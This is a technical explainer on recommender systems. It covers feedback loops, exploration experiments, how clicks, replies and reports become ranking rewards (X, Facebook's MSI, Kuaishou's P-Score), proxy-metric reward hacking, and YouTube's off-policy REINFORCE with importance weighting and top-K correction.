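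"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" proves that a user's interest in an item shown infinitely often degenerates weakly if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below that threshold. The interest degenerates strongly if, in addition, the size of each change is limited and an already extreme interest becomes more extreme at each step by at least a fixed amount on average.

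In their simulation, a system showed one user 5 of 100 items at a time. The chance of a click was $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$, and interest then changed as follows:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_t(a) + \delta(a) & \text{after a click} \\ \mu_t(a) - \delta(a) & \text{after no click} \end{cases}$$

Each $\delta(a)$ was a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. Over 5,000 steps, every system except random selection quickly narrowed to five items. Interests changed fastest when the system had information on which items were most self-reinforcing, and more slowly under methods that explore.

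In this set-up, $\delta(a)$ is negative for about half of the items, so a click lowers interest and a skip raises it, which keeps pulling interest back towards neutral. Interest in these items therefore can't go to an extreme in the strong sense, although Jiang and colleagues state that it does for every item. These items are still weakly degenerate, because a random walk with unlimited time eventually exceeds any bound. The weak theorem therefore covers interests that most people would call stable. The strong theorem depends on people's interests reinforcing themselves without limit, which the simulation assumes and does not test.

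Adding randomness did not always slow the drift in the simulation. When the system knew the user's interests, a little noise sped up the drift because the system happened upon more strongly self-reinforcing items, while larger amounts slowed it. Jiang and colleagues got the best results by combining continuous exploration with a catalogue that grew at least in proportion to time.

### Exploration and its price

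Exploration means showing uncertain items to learn about them, as bandit methods do. One common method, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws a random value from each range, and shows the item with the highest draw. In the example, B has not been shown since round 1, so its range is still wide after round 2, and its draw would beat A's about 18 percent of the time. About 180 of the next 1,000 people would see B. At its true click rate, B would get 18 more clicks, and its estimated rate would rise from 7.0 to 8.9 percent.

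If B really were worse, most of those views would be wasted. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, 2026) notes that systems usually start by assuming a new item has a 50 percent chance of success. That is far above the real rate in a large marketplace, so they show weak items too often. In an online experiment on personalised thumbnails at the games platform Roblox, a more realistic starting assumption reduced these wasted views and increased the rate at which people went on to play.

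Google has published the most detailed trials. In *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) reserved one slot in the feed of a platform with billions of users for new or little-seen items. Once enough people had consumed an item, it left the slot and competed in the main system. Items discovered by one test group could appear in the other group's feed, so the engineers split the catalogue as well as the users. Over a month, positive interactions with fresh content rose by 2.52 percent and time spent on small providers' content by 5.5 percent, while total time on the platform fell by 0.12 percent. Providers in the exploration group also uploaded more.

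In a similar trial on a short-video platform, Su and colleagues counted the items that succeeded after exploration had ended. Over three months, about 50 percent more items passed each threshold from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions. To test whether users benefit from a larger catalogue, they hid a random share of it from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, estimated by a model of survey answers, fell roughly in proportion to the share hidden. This is indirect evidence for exploration, because random removal also hides established hits, which people may miss more than the items that exploration would add.

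Splitting the catalogue can itself affect an experiment's results, because each group has fewer posts to see. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) compared a group that could see posts from 10 percent of creators with one that could see posts from 70 percent. Completed views of exploration content were 19.0 percent lower in the 10 percent group. The effects measured in such split experiments may therefore differ in size from those on the full platform.

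Su and colleagues also built exploration into the ranker. Instead of the network's score for how likely a user is to finish a video, their system uses a random draw around that score, with variance

$$\sigma^2\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \phi, \qquad \Sigma = \epsilon I + \sum_{\tau} \phi_\tau \phi_\tau^{\top}$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's final internal vector for the user and video, the sum runs over the logged examples, $\sigma^2$ sets the overall amount of exploration, and $\epsilon I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The variance is large when few logged examples resemble the current one. In a six-week test, this version increased both the number of satisfied daily users and interactions with fresh videos.

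Other companies report gains without a visible loss. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) describes a method used at Meta that shows new videos first to their creators' social connections, then to people similar to those who responded. Distribution of new videos rose by 36 percent while the engagement rate on them held steady. *NEXT* (2026) reports that adding an exploratory source of candidates on a platform with about 100 million users increased watch time by 0.53 percent and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51 percent. The companies measured these gains themselves and chose which methods to publish, so failed attempts are probably underrepresented.

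Only one of these trials directly tested whether a model performs worse when it is trained on the results of its own system's choices. Su and colleagues trained one copy of a ranking model on logs from the ordinary system and another on logs from a system that explored. They used both copies in the same non-exploring system, so that only the training data differed. The copy trained on exploration logs made less uncertain predictions and led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage was still growing after three months.

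## How clicks, watch time and return visits become a reward

Platforms want people to find their feeds worth returning to, but that goal is too broad to train a network on. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that the goal of keeping users entertained doesn't determine which post a given person should see next. Training requires a number for each recommendation, which the platform has to calculate from things it can record, such as clicks, seconds watched and reports.

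### Adding up predicted actions

The usual method is the weighted sum that X's ranker uses, $S = \sum_k w_k p_k$. Changing the weights can reorder a feed even when the predictions stay the same. The table gives invented probabilities for two posts. A like has a weight of 1 and a report a weight of −20.

| | Like | Reply | Report | Score if a reply has weight 1 | Score if a reply has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
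| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Post A is pleasant, while post B starts more conversations and annoys more people. A ranks first if a reply counts as much as a like, but B ranks first if a reply counts ten times as much. The order flips at a reply weight of 2.25. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would not change the ranking, which depends only on their ratios.

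The same weights can define a reward for reinforcement learning. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the user took action $k$ and 0 otherwise. The reward for one recommendation is then $r = \sum_k w_k y_k$, and its expected value is $\sum_k w_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of action $k$. A supervised ranker that sorts posts by this weighted sum therefore behaves like a one-step policy trained on that reward, as long as its predictions are accurate. With either training method, someone has to choose the weights.

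JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on X's latest code, describes about sixty predicted quantities. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports the post has received, so the readers who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score. A 1 in 2,000 chance that the viewer will report the post lowers its score by 0.117 points, about as much as a 23 percent chance of a like raises it.

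X's weights also reflect choices about what kind of platform it should be. The reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the viewer follow each other. Each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. In 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, published an earlier formula that apparently did not count pauses while scrolling. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed this omission in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, arguing that rewarding such pauses promotes posts that people can't help staring at. Twitter kept the weights outside the main code because it changed them often.

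### Kuaishou's learned score

Kuaishou has hundreds of competing goals from users, creators and the company itself. The *OneRec Technical Report* argues that tuning the weights on these goals by hand is inaccurate and applies the same trade-off to everyone. OneRec's main reward is instead the P-Score (preference score), which a neural network computes.

The network has a separate tower for each action, such as a like or a long view, and each tower learns to predict its own action. A final set of layers takes the towers' internal vectors, along with information about the user and the video, and outputs one number $p$ between 0 and 1. Engineers train this output on the labels for all the actions at once:

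$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k w_k \big[\, y_k \log p + (1-y_k)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

If someone liked a video but didn't comment on it, the like raises $p$ and the missing comment lowers it. The weight $w_k$ sets how strongly each label affects $p$. Kuaishou's engineers still choose these weights by hand, and they report adjusting them until the score predicted every action better.

The formula makes the P-Score less different from a weighted sum than it sounds. If action $k$ has probability $p_k$, the average loss is smallest at

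$$p = \frac{\sum_k w_k p_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This is the old weighted sum divided by a constant, so a network that minimised the loss perfectly would rank videos in the same order as a weighted sum with the same weights. Kuaishou's engineers credit the P-Score with adapting to each user, but the weights in the formula are the same for everyone. Any adaptation beyond what is already in the predictions must come from a real network not fully minimising the loss, or from details missing from the formula. The P-Score may well be a better predictor in practice, but engineers still have to decide how much weight to give a comment.

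### When longer sessions mean less value

Both scores assume that people do what they want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. That would have been fine if the bowl had contained salad, but the guest is hoping that someone will take the chips away.

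Their model divides a user into two parts. "System 2" has considered wishes. It gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability $q$. "System 1" is impulsive. With probability $p$, an item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Every item also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. From these definitions, the average session length and its net value to system 2 are

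$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{W p}{1-p}$$

The first term of the length is the number of items the user wants. The second is the number they watch after they've had enough. The table shows the results for $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$, with invented values for $p$ and $q$.

| | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value |
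|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0.5$) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Feed that stays worthwhile for longer ($q = 0.944$, $p = 0.5$) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Feed that is harder to put down ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0.9$) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the last two feeds. If $p$ rises a little further, to 0.92, a visit has negative value, and the user stops coming because System 2 decides whether to open the app. As $p$ rises, engagement therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero, which resembles heavy users suddenly deleting their accounts.

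Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that cares only about its users' well-being but fails them because it draws the wrong conclusion from their behaviour. Their model depends on treating the wishes of system 2, the deliberate part of the mind, as the person's real ones, which is a philosophical choice as much as a psychological one. The model also doesn't show how much of a real feed is content that people consume on impulse.

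### What users say about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what people said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like that one. The experiment doesn't concern reinforcement learning, but Twitter's ranker predicted engagement, the same kind of score that recommendation models trained with reinforcement learning use as a reward.

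The researchers measured the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the newest-first feed.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
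| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

On average, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in a chronological feed, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. In Twitter's earlier internal experiments, the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

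The researchers then built a third feed for each person. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and almost all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the hostility fell sharply and the feed didn't become more one-sided.

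The pool held only twenty tweets, and Twitter's own algorithm had picked about half of them, so a platform that ranked millions of posts by stated preference might get a different result. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The study covers a single moment, so it can't show how tweet authors would change what they write under a different ranking.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or tradition, and used a language model to label the values in posts from their feeds in autumn 2024. The values in posts by followed accounts had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values, while the values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15. This second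 correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slightly positive one for Republicans.

The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People seem to reply partly to argue. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, so users who argue with strangers may see more posts that they want to argue with. The evidence that people reply partly to argue is thin, because the data on individual behaviour contain only 961 actions by 149 people. About 65 of these would be replies if the 6.8 percent share that Epstein and colleagues give applies to them. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test.

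Engagement still carries some information about what people want. Likes and reposts track people's values, and users slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets overall. Twitter claimed in a 2019 post on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, that its metrics and user surveys both showed people were more satisfied with a ranked timeline. This is a company's account of its own product, but it isn't implausible, since most people who abandon a dull video after two seconds don't want to watch it.

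Besides getting few answers, surveys may attract people who differ from those who decline, and the answers get worse as people tire. People can also sincerely ask for a feed that flatters their own side. The choice of signal doesn't always have the same effect. An earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while the Twitter experiment suggested the opposite for political groups.

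### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017 people were liking, commenting on and resharing Facebook posts less than before. The company responded in early 2018 with a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), describes how the metric was built, drawing on internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said at the time that Facebook had slightly overvalued time spent and undervalued meaningful interactions.

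Staff had little over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who responded mattered more than how. They also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post after getting more feedback. The result for the first half of 2018 was a points scale:

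| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it contained at least five different words or word fragments, and gave an insult the same points as a compliment of the same length. It could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment by a stranger was therefore worth 9 points, as much as 18 likes from fellow group members.

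The change worked by the company's main measures. A 2019 internal note credits MSI with increases in interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed. But Facebook found in April 2018 that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries.

Its researchers also found unintended effects. In a November 2018 memo, one researcher reported that links from BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers and domains. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this. In April 2019 another researcher reported complaints from European political parties that the new feed rewarded provocative, low-quality posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had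 risen from half to 80 percent.

These documents are better evidence about incentives than about harm. The link between negative comments and clicks is a correlation, and some topics may attract both. Parties also have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own tone. The points were only part of the ranking, which used more than 10,000 variables according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaks. Still, several parties independently said they had changed what they produced in response to the score. That kind of effect doesn't show up when a company tests a new ranking on a small share of users for a short time.

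The reaction emojis attracted the most attention. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reported that "angry" had counted five times as much as a like since 2017. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts that one employee had warned this could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and clickbait. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that all the reactions had the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". This fairly answers the charge that the formula singled out anger, but it doesn't address comments, which could earn six times as many points as any emoji.

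A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", because the feed had already considered likes, comments and shares. She said the company had based it on extensive research, run three tests before the launch and updated the formula continually since. Facebook cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 and announced in September 2020 that it would go to zero. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. According to a planning document from July 2020, the team asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

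### Attempts to reward considered preferences

A platform can train a network on a small number of survey answers to predict how everyone else would answer. Su and colleagues used such a model to evaluate their exploration trials. A predicted answer could also enter the weighted sum like any other $p_k$, but it would carry over the biases of the people who answered, and engineers would still have to choose its weight. X's code reserves a place in the feed for an occasional survey, according to JOPR, but engagement remains the main target of ranking across the industry.

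Researchers have proposed ways to combine the two kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues describe their earlier method, which counts passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with users' stated preferences and predicts them. They also describe a system by Agarwal and colleagues (2024) that infers considered preferences from when people come back. Using return visits this way fits the chips model, in which system 2 controls the decision to open the app. But return visits are harder to use than clicks. Someone who comes back on Thursday has seen hundreds of videos since Monday, any of which could have influenced the return, and predicting rewards over days or weeks requires further methods.

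Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, avoid assigning a reward to each video by hand. A person or a program compares two users' histories and picks the better one. A network then learns a reward $\hat r$ for each recommendation so that the sums of these rewards explain the choices:

$$P(\text{history 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

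If the rewards in one history add up to 3 and those in the other add up to 2, the model predicts a 73 percent chance that the judge prefers the first. Xue and colleagues call this learning from human preferences, but the preferences are the judge's, and the judge favours histories in which the user becomes more active. The users never say whether they wanted this. The method makes long-term engagement easier to optimise, but it does not make engagement a better measure of what people value.

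### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward without delivering what the reward was meant to stand for. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a precise definition from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. It involves a measured reward, a true reward that nobody can observe directly, and an existing policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Under the existing policy, the two rewards have a positive correlation $r$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ trained on the measured reward does worse on the true one than the existing policy did:

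$$J(\pi, R_{\text{true}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{true}})$$

In the chips example, suppose a platform trains on session length and moves from the original feed to the one that is harder to put down. Its reward rises from 11 to 19, while the value to the user falls from 9 to 1. Session length could have been closely correlated with value to the user under the original feed, but that correlation describes only the situations that the old policy produced. Training on the measured reward favours situations in which that reward is high, whether or not the true reward is also high.

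One remedy is to limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. Liu, Sun and Zheng prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With both rewards in standard deviations, let $g$ be the gain in measured reward and $D$ a measure of how much the mix of situations and recommendations has changed. The true reward then changes by at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D - g^2}$$

With $g = 0.5$ and $D = 1$, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees a small improvement in the true reward, 0.07 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the true reward could fall by half a standard deviation. The bound applies only if the old policy could have made every recommendation the new one might make in the same situation, so it doesn't cover exploration of unseen items. A platform would also need to know the correlation $r$, which it can't estimate without some independent measure of what users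 value.

The fault behind reward hacking in a recommender is often mundane, and Facebook's records contain several kinds. One was a *wrong weight*. The formula gave too many points for "angry" reactions, which Facebook could fix by changing a number.

The score did not account for the hostility of comments, which was a *missing factor*. Two posts with equal numbers of likes and long comments got equal scores even if one discussion was friendly and the other vicious. Changing the weights for likes and comments could not separate them, so fixing this takes a new signal, such as a classifier for hostile comments or a survey question.

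Counting deleted and single-character comments as interactions was a *flaw in the measurement*, because they were hardly conversation. The "haha" reaction had a similar problem in Myanmar, where people took it as an insult on posts that weren't jokes. The remedy for such flaws is to change what the system records or how it interprets the record in a given country. When the reward is a network's prediction, as in OneRec, the network's errors are measurement flaws too, and training can steer the policy towards them.

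## Learning a recommendation policy from logged interactions

Once a platform has chosen a reward, it must use logged recommendations to train a policy that increases that reward. The best-documented method is YouTube's version of REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely if high rewards followed it. Chen and colleagues used it to train one of the systems that selected candidate videos for YouTube's home page and the panel beside a playing video. They preferred it to methods that predict long-term value because those methods can become unstable with deep networks.

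### The policy and its update

The network summarises the user's history in a vector $s$, the user state, and updates it one video at a time:

$$s_{t+1} = z_t \odot \tanh(s_t) + i_t \odot \tanh(W u_{a_t})$$

Here $u_{a_t}$ is the embedding of the latest video, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The network computes $z_t$ and $i_t$, lists of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current state and the video. An entry near 0 removes the matching part of the old state if it is in $z_t$, or of the new video if it is in $i_t$. The network also receives the page, the device and the time. Videos that earned no reward don't change the state, because the team assumed users had hardly noticed them.

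A function called softmax then turns the state into a probability for every video:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(s \cdot v_a / T)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(s \cdot v_{a'} / T)}$$

Each video has a second embedding $v_a$ for this purpose. If only three videos existed and their dot products with the state were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more equal. In practice the sum runs over millions of videos, so the team used a sample of them in training and ran a fast search for the highest-scoring ones when answering requests.

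Training has to find the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters so that the expected reward rises. For a single choice, the expected reward is $\sum_a \pi(a)R(a)$. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient is $\sum_a \pi(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$. This is an average over the policy's own choices, which means that a sample of those choices is enough to estimate it. For a whole session it becomes

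$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards from recommendation $t$ onwards. YouTube added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so a video got credit for much of what the user watched afterwards.

In the three-video example, suppose the system shows the third video and earns a reward of 10. The update raises that video's score in proportion to $10 \times (1 - 0.09) = 9.1$ and lowers the other two scores in proportion to 6.65 and 2.45. A reward of 1 would make the update a tenth as large.

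### What goes wrong with someone else's logs

This update needs on-policy data, which YouTube didn't have. If engineers apply it to the logs of an old system $\beta$ anyway, each video's reward counts as often as that system showed the video. Training then converges to

$$\pi(a) = \frac{r(a)\,\beta(a)}{\sum_{a'} r(a')\,\beta(a')}$$

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with ten items, in which item $i$ always earns a reward of $i$. The old system favours the worst items, showing item $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$. Without correction, training pushes the new policy towards showing item $i$ with probability $i(11-i)/220$.

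| Item | Reward | Probability in the old system | Probability after uncorrected learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8% | 4.5% |

The best item ends up no more likely to be chosen than the worst. The average reward is 5.5, which is higher than the old system's 4 but the same as choosing at random would give.

Retraining would slowly correct this if all the new data came from the latest policy, because each round multiplies the probabilities by the rewards again. Even then, item 10 would not become the most likely choice until the seventh round. But at YouTube, the new data also included other recommenders' choices.

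### The importance weight

The remedy rests on a simple identity. For any quantity $f$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a) f(a) = \sum_a \beta(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\, f(a)$$

An average over the new policy's choices therefore equals an average over the old system's choices in which each choice is weighted by $\pi(a)/\beta(a)$, called the importance weight. In the simulation, suppose the new policy initially gives every item a probability of 10 percent. Item 10 then gets a weight of $0.1/0.018 = 5.5$ and item 1 gets $0.1/0.182 = 0.55$. Item 10 appears a tenth as often in the logs, but its weight is ten times as large, so the two differences cancel. Item 10's total influence is then ten times that of item 1 because its reward is ten times as large, and the corrected learning converges on item 10.

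A session requires more than one ratio. The full weight for a recommendation at step $t$ is

$$\omega_t = \frac{d^{\pi}(s_t)}{d^{\beta}(s_t)} \times \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \prod_{t' > t} \frac{\pi(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}{\beta(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})}$$

The first factor compares how often the two policies bring users into this state. The second compares how likely each policy is to make this recommendation. The third does the same for all later recommendations, whose rewards are part of $R_t$.

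A product of many ratios can become very large or very small. If each of ten later recommendations is twice as likely under the new policy, the third factor is 1,024, and if each is half as likely, it is about 0.001. A few sessions could then dominate the update, so the YouTube team kept only the middle factor.

This makes the estimate steadier but biased. Rawat points out that the approximation corrects for which video the old system chose in a given state, but not for how often the new policy would reach that state or what it would recommend next. Suppose the old system usually followed the first part of a documentary with the second part, and the new policy wouldn't. The first part still gets credit for the hour people spent on the second. The policy therefore learns which videos work well when the old system chooses what comes next. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that the resulting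 loss of reward is limited by how much the two policies differ, so the approximation is least reliable when the new policy changes the most.

### Estimating the old policy

Calculating the weight requires the probability that the old system would show a given video to a given user, but YouTube had no record of it. The team did not control many of the recommenders that produced the logs, and some always made the same choice in the same situation, so their probabilities would have been 0 or 1.

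The team added a second softmax output, or head, to the network. It takes the same user state and predicts which video the old policy, a mixture of recommenders, showed. The main head learns only from videos that earned a reward, but the second head learns from every video in the log, since leaving out the ignored ones would distort its estimate. The team also prevented the second head's updates from changing the user state. Using a separate network for the old policy took more computation and didn't improve the results.

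Researchers can assign a probability of 50 percent to each of two advertisements even if the system that showed them never chose at random. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) justifies this with a system that always shows advertisement A on one day and B on the next. If both days have equal traffic, the log looks as if the system had tossed a coin for each visitor. The argument also requires the visitors on the two days to be alike, which they may not be if one day is a Sunday.

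The problem is more serious when the old system used information that the new network lacks. Suppose the old system showed a baking video only to the baker's subscribers, and the new network's input doesn't include subscriptions. From the log, the network will learn that people with a certain viewing history loved the video, and no reweighting will reveal that non-subscribers with the same history never saw it. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (2019) found signs of such hidden information in Criteo's advertising logs, where a model using the published features couldn't reproduce the probabilities that the ad system had recorded. *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) offers partial protection with an estimator that combines a model of the old policy with a model of the rewards. Given enough data, the estimator is right if either model is right.

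### Recommending several videos at once

The update so far trains a policy to pick one video, and such a policy ends up putting nearly all its probability on its favourite. YouTube needed a whole set. The team treated the set as $K$ independent draws from the policy with duplicates removed. A video with probability $p$ then appears in the set with probability

$$\alpha = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

because it is missing only if all $K$ draws miss it. The new objective multiplies rewards by $\alpha$ instead of $p$. By the chain rule, its gradient equals the old one times the derivative of $\alpha$ with respect to $p$:

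$$\lambda_K = \frac{d\alpha}{dp} = K(1-p)^{K-1}$$

This multiplier is the top-K correction, and for $K = 16$ it takes the following values.

| Probability per draw ($p$) | Chance of being in the set | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 97.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 0.0005 |

A rewarded video with a probability of 1 percent gets an update almost 14 times as large as before. At 50 percent, the update is close to zero, because the video is already practically certain to be in the set and raising its probability further would gain almost nothing. Other videos can then take up the remaining probability.

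In a second simulation with ten items, one item had a reward of 10, another had 9, and the rest had 1. The ordinary correction put almost all the probability on the first item. The top-2 correction split it between the first and second items, roughly 60 to 40 according to Rawat's reading of the published chart. The exact optimum under the formula is a 53 to 47 split. Two draws from a policy with that split earn 14.3 on average after removing duplicates, compared with 10 for a policy that always draws the first item.

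The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video in the set, and that a video's value doesn't depend on the others. Neither assumption is quite true of a page of thumbnails. Under these assumptions, the value of five near-identical videos is the sum of their separate values, so this training doesn't favor a varied set.

### The experiments on YouTube

The team tested these changes on live traffic for several days at a time. The results describe YouTube in 2018 or earlier. The percentages in the table compare each change with the control group in the same row, and a dash means no figure was published.

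| Change | Control group | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration data from 5% of users | Model without randomness, trained on the same amount of data | +0.07% | – |
| Importance weights | Model that weights examples only by reward | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction with $K = 16$ | Importance weights without top-K | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| $K = 1$ | $K = 16$ | −0.66% | – |
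| $K = 2$ | $K = 16$ | −0.35% | – |
| $K = 8$, in a follow-up | $K = 16$ | +0.15% | – |
| Maximum weight raised from about 20 to about 148 | Maximum of about 20 | −0.52% | – |

The gains can't be added up, because each successful change became part of the next control group. Setting $K$ to 1 removes the top-K correction, but this produced a loss of 0.66 percent, smaller than the 0.85 percent gain from introducing the correction. The production model and its logs had changed between the two tests, and chance may also have contributed to the difference.

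The second row is the most informative about importance weighting because its control is close to ordinary supervised prediction, with rewarded examples counted more heavily. Adding the weights nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the control model's top ranks, so the method reduced the advantage of videos that were already prominent. Viewing time didn't change, but people viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more. It could equally mean that people gave up on videos sooner. Chen and colleagues also counted the next experiment as an improvement, although the number of videos viewed fell while viewing time rose.

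### Where the correction fails

The weights become unreliable when the old system rarely showed an item. In the first simulation, evaluating a policy that always picks item 10 means giving one row in 55 a weight of 55 and the rest a weight of zero. The ratios can be far more extreme with a real catalogue. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* reports that the weights in the Criteo data appeared to have no finite variance, so their average may not settle down even with more data. A video with a logging probability of one in a million can get an enormous update if its only viewer happens to like it.

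YouTube dealt with this by capping the weight at $e^3$, or about 20. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* instead sets a minimum for the estimated logging probability, which has a similar effect. *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016) also truncates the weights, and notes that this introduces bias. The cap affects videos that the new policy is much more likely to recommend than the old system was, so it leaves the new policy somewhat biased towards the old system's recommendations. In YouTube's last experiment, viewing time fell when the team raised the cap, which suggests that the lower cap was worth the added bias there.

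Researchers have looked for less drastic ways to reduce the variance. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) derives the best constant to subtract from the rewards before weighting them. Subtracting it lowers the variance without adding bias, but the method was developed for one-step decisions. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (2022) avoids importance weights by making only local changes to the old policy. The YouTube team also tried penalising distance from the old policy, but that brought no further gain.

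Weighting cannot correct for items that the old system never showed, because they have no rows in the log. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that training can then choose a bad policy even with unlimited data. In the paper's example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 on average, and a bad one earns −0.7. Suppose the bad policy recommends never-shown items 60 percent of the time, earns −1 each time it does, and averages −0.25 on the rest. The log contains none of those −1 rewards, so the estimate for the bad policy is $0.4 \times (-0.25) = -0.1$, the same as for the good one.

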